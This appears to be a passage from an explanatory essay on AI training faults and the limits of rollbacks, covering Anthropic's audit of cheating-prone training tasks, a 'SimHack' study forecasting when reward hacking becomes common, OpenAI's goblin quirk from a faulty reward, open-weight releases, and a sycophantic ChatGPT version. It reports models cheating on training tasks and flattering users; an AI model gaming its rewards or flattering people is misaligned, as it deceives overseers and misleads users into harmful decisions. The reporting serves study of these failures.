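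By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the task sets for problems such as cheating or incorrect settings. It put those sets back into use only after repairing them. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and the faulty tasks had stayed in use too long.

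*SimHack* (2026) tries to predict, before a training run starts, the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts will involve cheating. If such predictions prove reliable, a developer could schedule audits and keep extra checkpoints before that step. Waiting until the predicted step would be too late, because cheating would already be as common as honest work.

A faulty reward can also outlast the model that learned from it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI had rewarded one model for a playful "Nerdy" personality, and the reward program happened to give higher scores to metaphors about creatures. The Nerdy setting produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as elsewhere. The habit then spread to responses without that setting.

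Users and employees noticed this habit, which, unlike a loss spike, didn't show up in a training measurement. By the time OpenAI had found the cause and removed the reward, it had already begun training GPT-5.5, whose training data contained many more goblins. The company dealt with them in its coding tool by adding an instruction to the prompt. Rolling back the weights would not have cleaned the data, so a developer who restores an earlier model also has to find out where the faulty model's output has gone.

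### What a rollback cannot recall

OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for everyone because users reached it through the company's servers. A developer that has published a model's weights can't do this. Anyone can download the models described in *K2-Horizon* and run them on their own computers. If the team discovered a serious fault, it could withdraw the files and publish a corrected version, but copies already downloaded would keep working.

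The team also published 380 checkpoints from different stages of training. These help outside researchers find when a fault appeared, and Anthropic's experiment shows why that is valuable. They also let a user return to a version from before the developers corrected a fault. Because r is close to zero after weights are published, someone who plans to publish them should do the most demanding tests first.

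A rollback also cannot reverse what a model has already done to people. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI, and the sycophantic version was in service for several days. A newspaper article about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling" prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode. If a user had left a job or ended a friendship because the model praised the idea, restoring the old version would not have changed that.

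The best remaining remedy is a compensating action. A company could mark the conversations users had with a faulty version and advise those users to reconsider any important answers they received. The company should also exclude ratings from those days from future training, since many may have rewarded the flattery.
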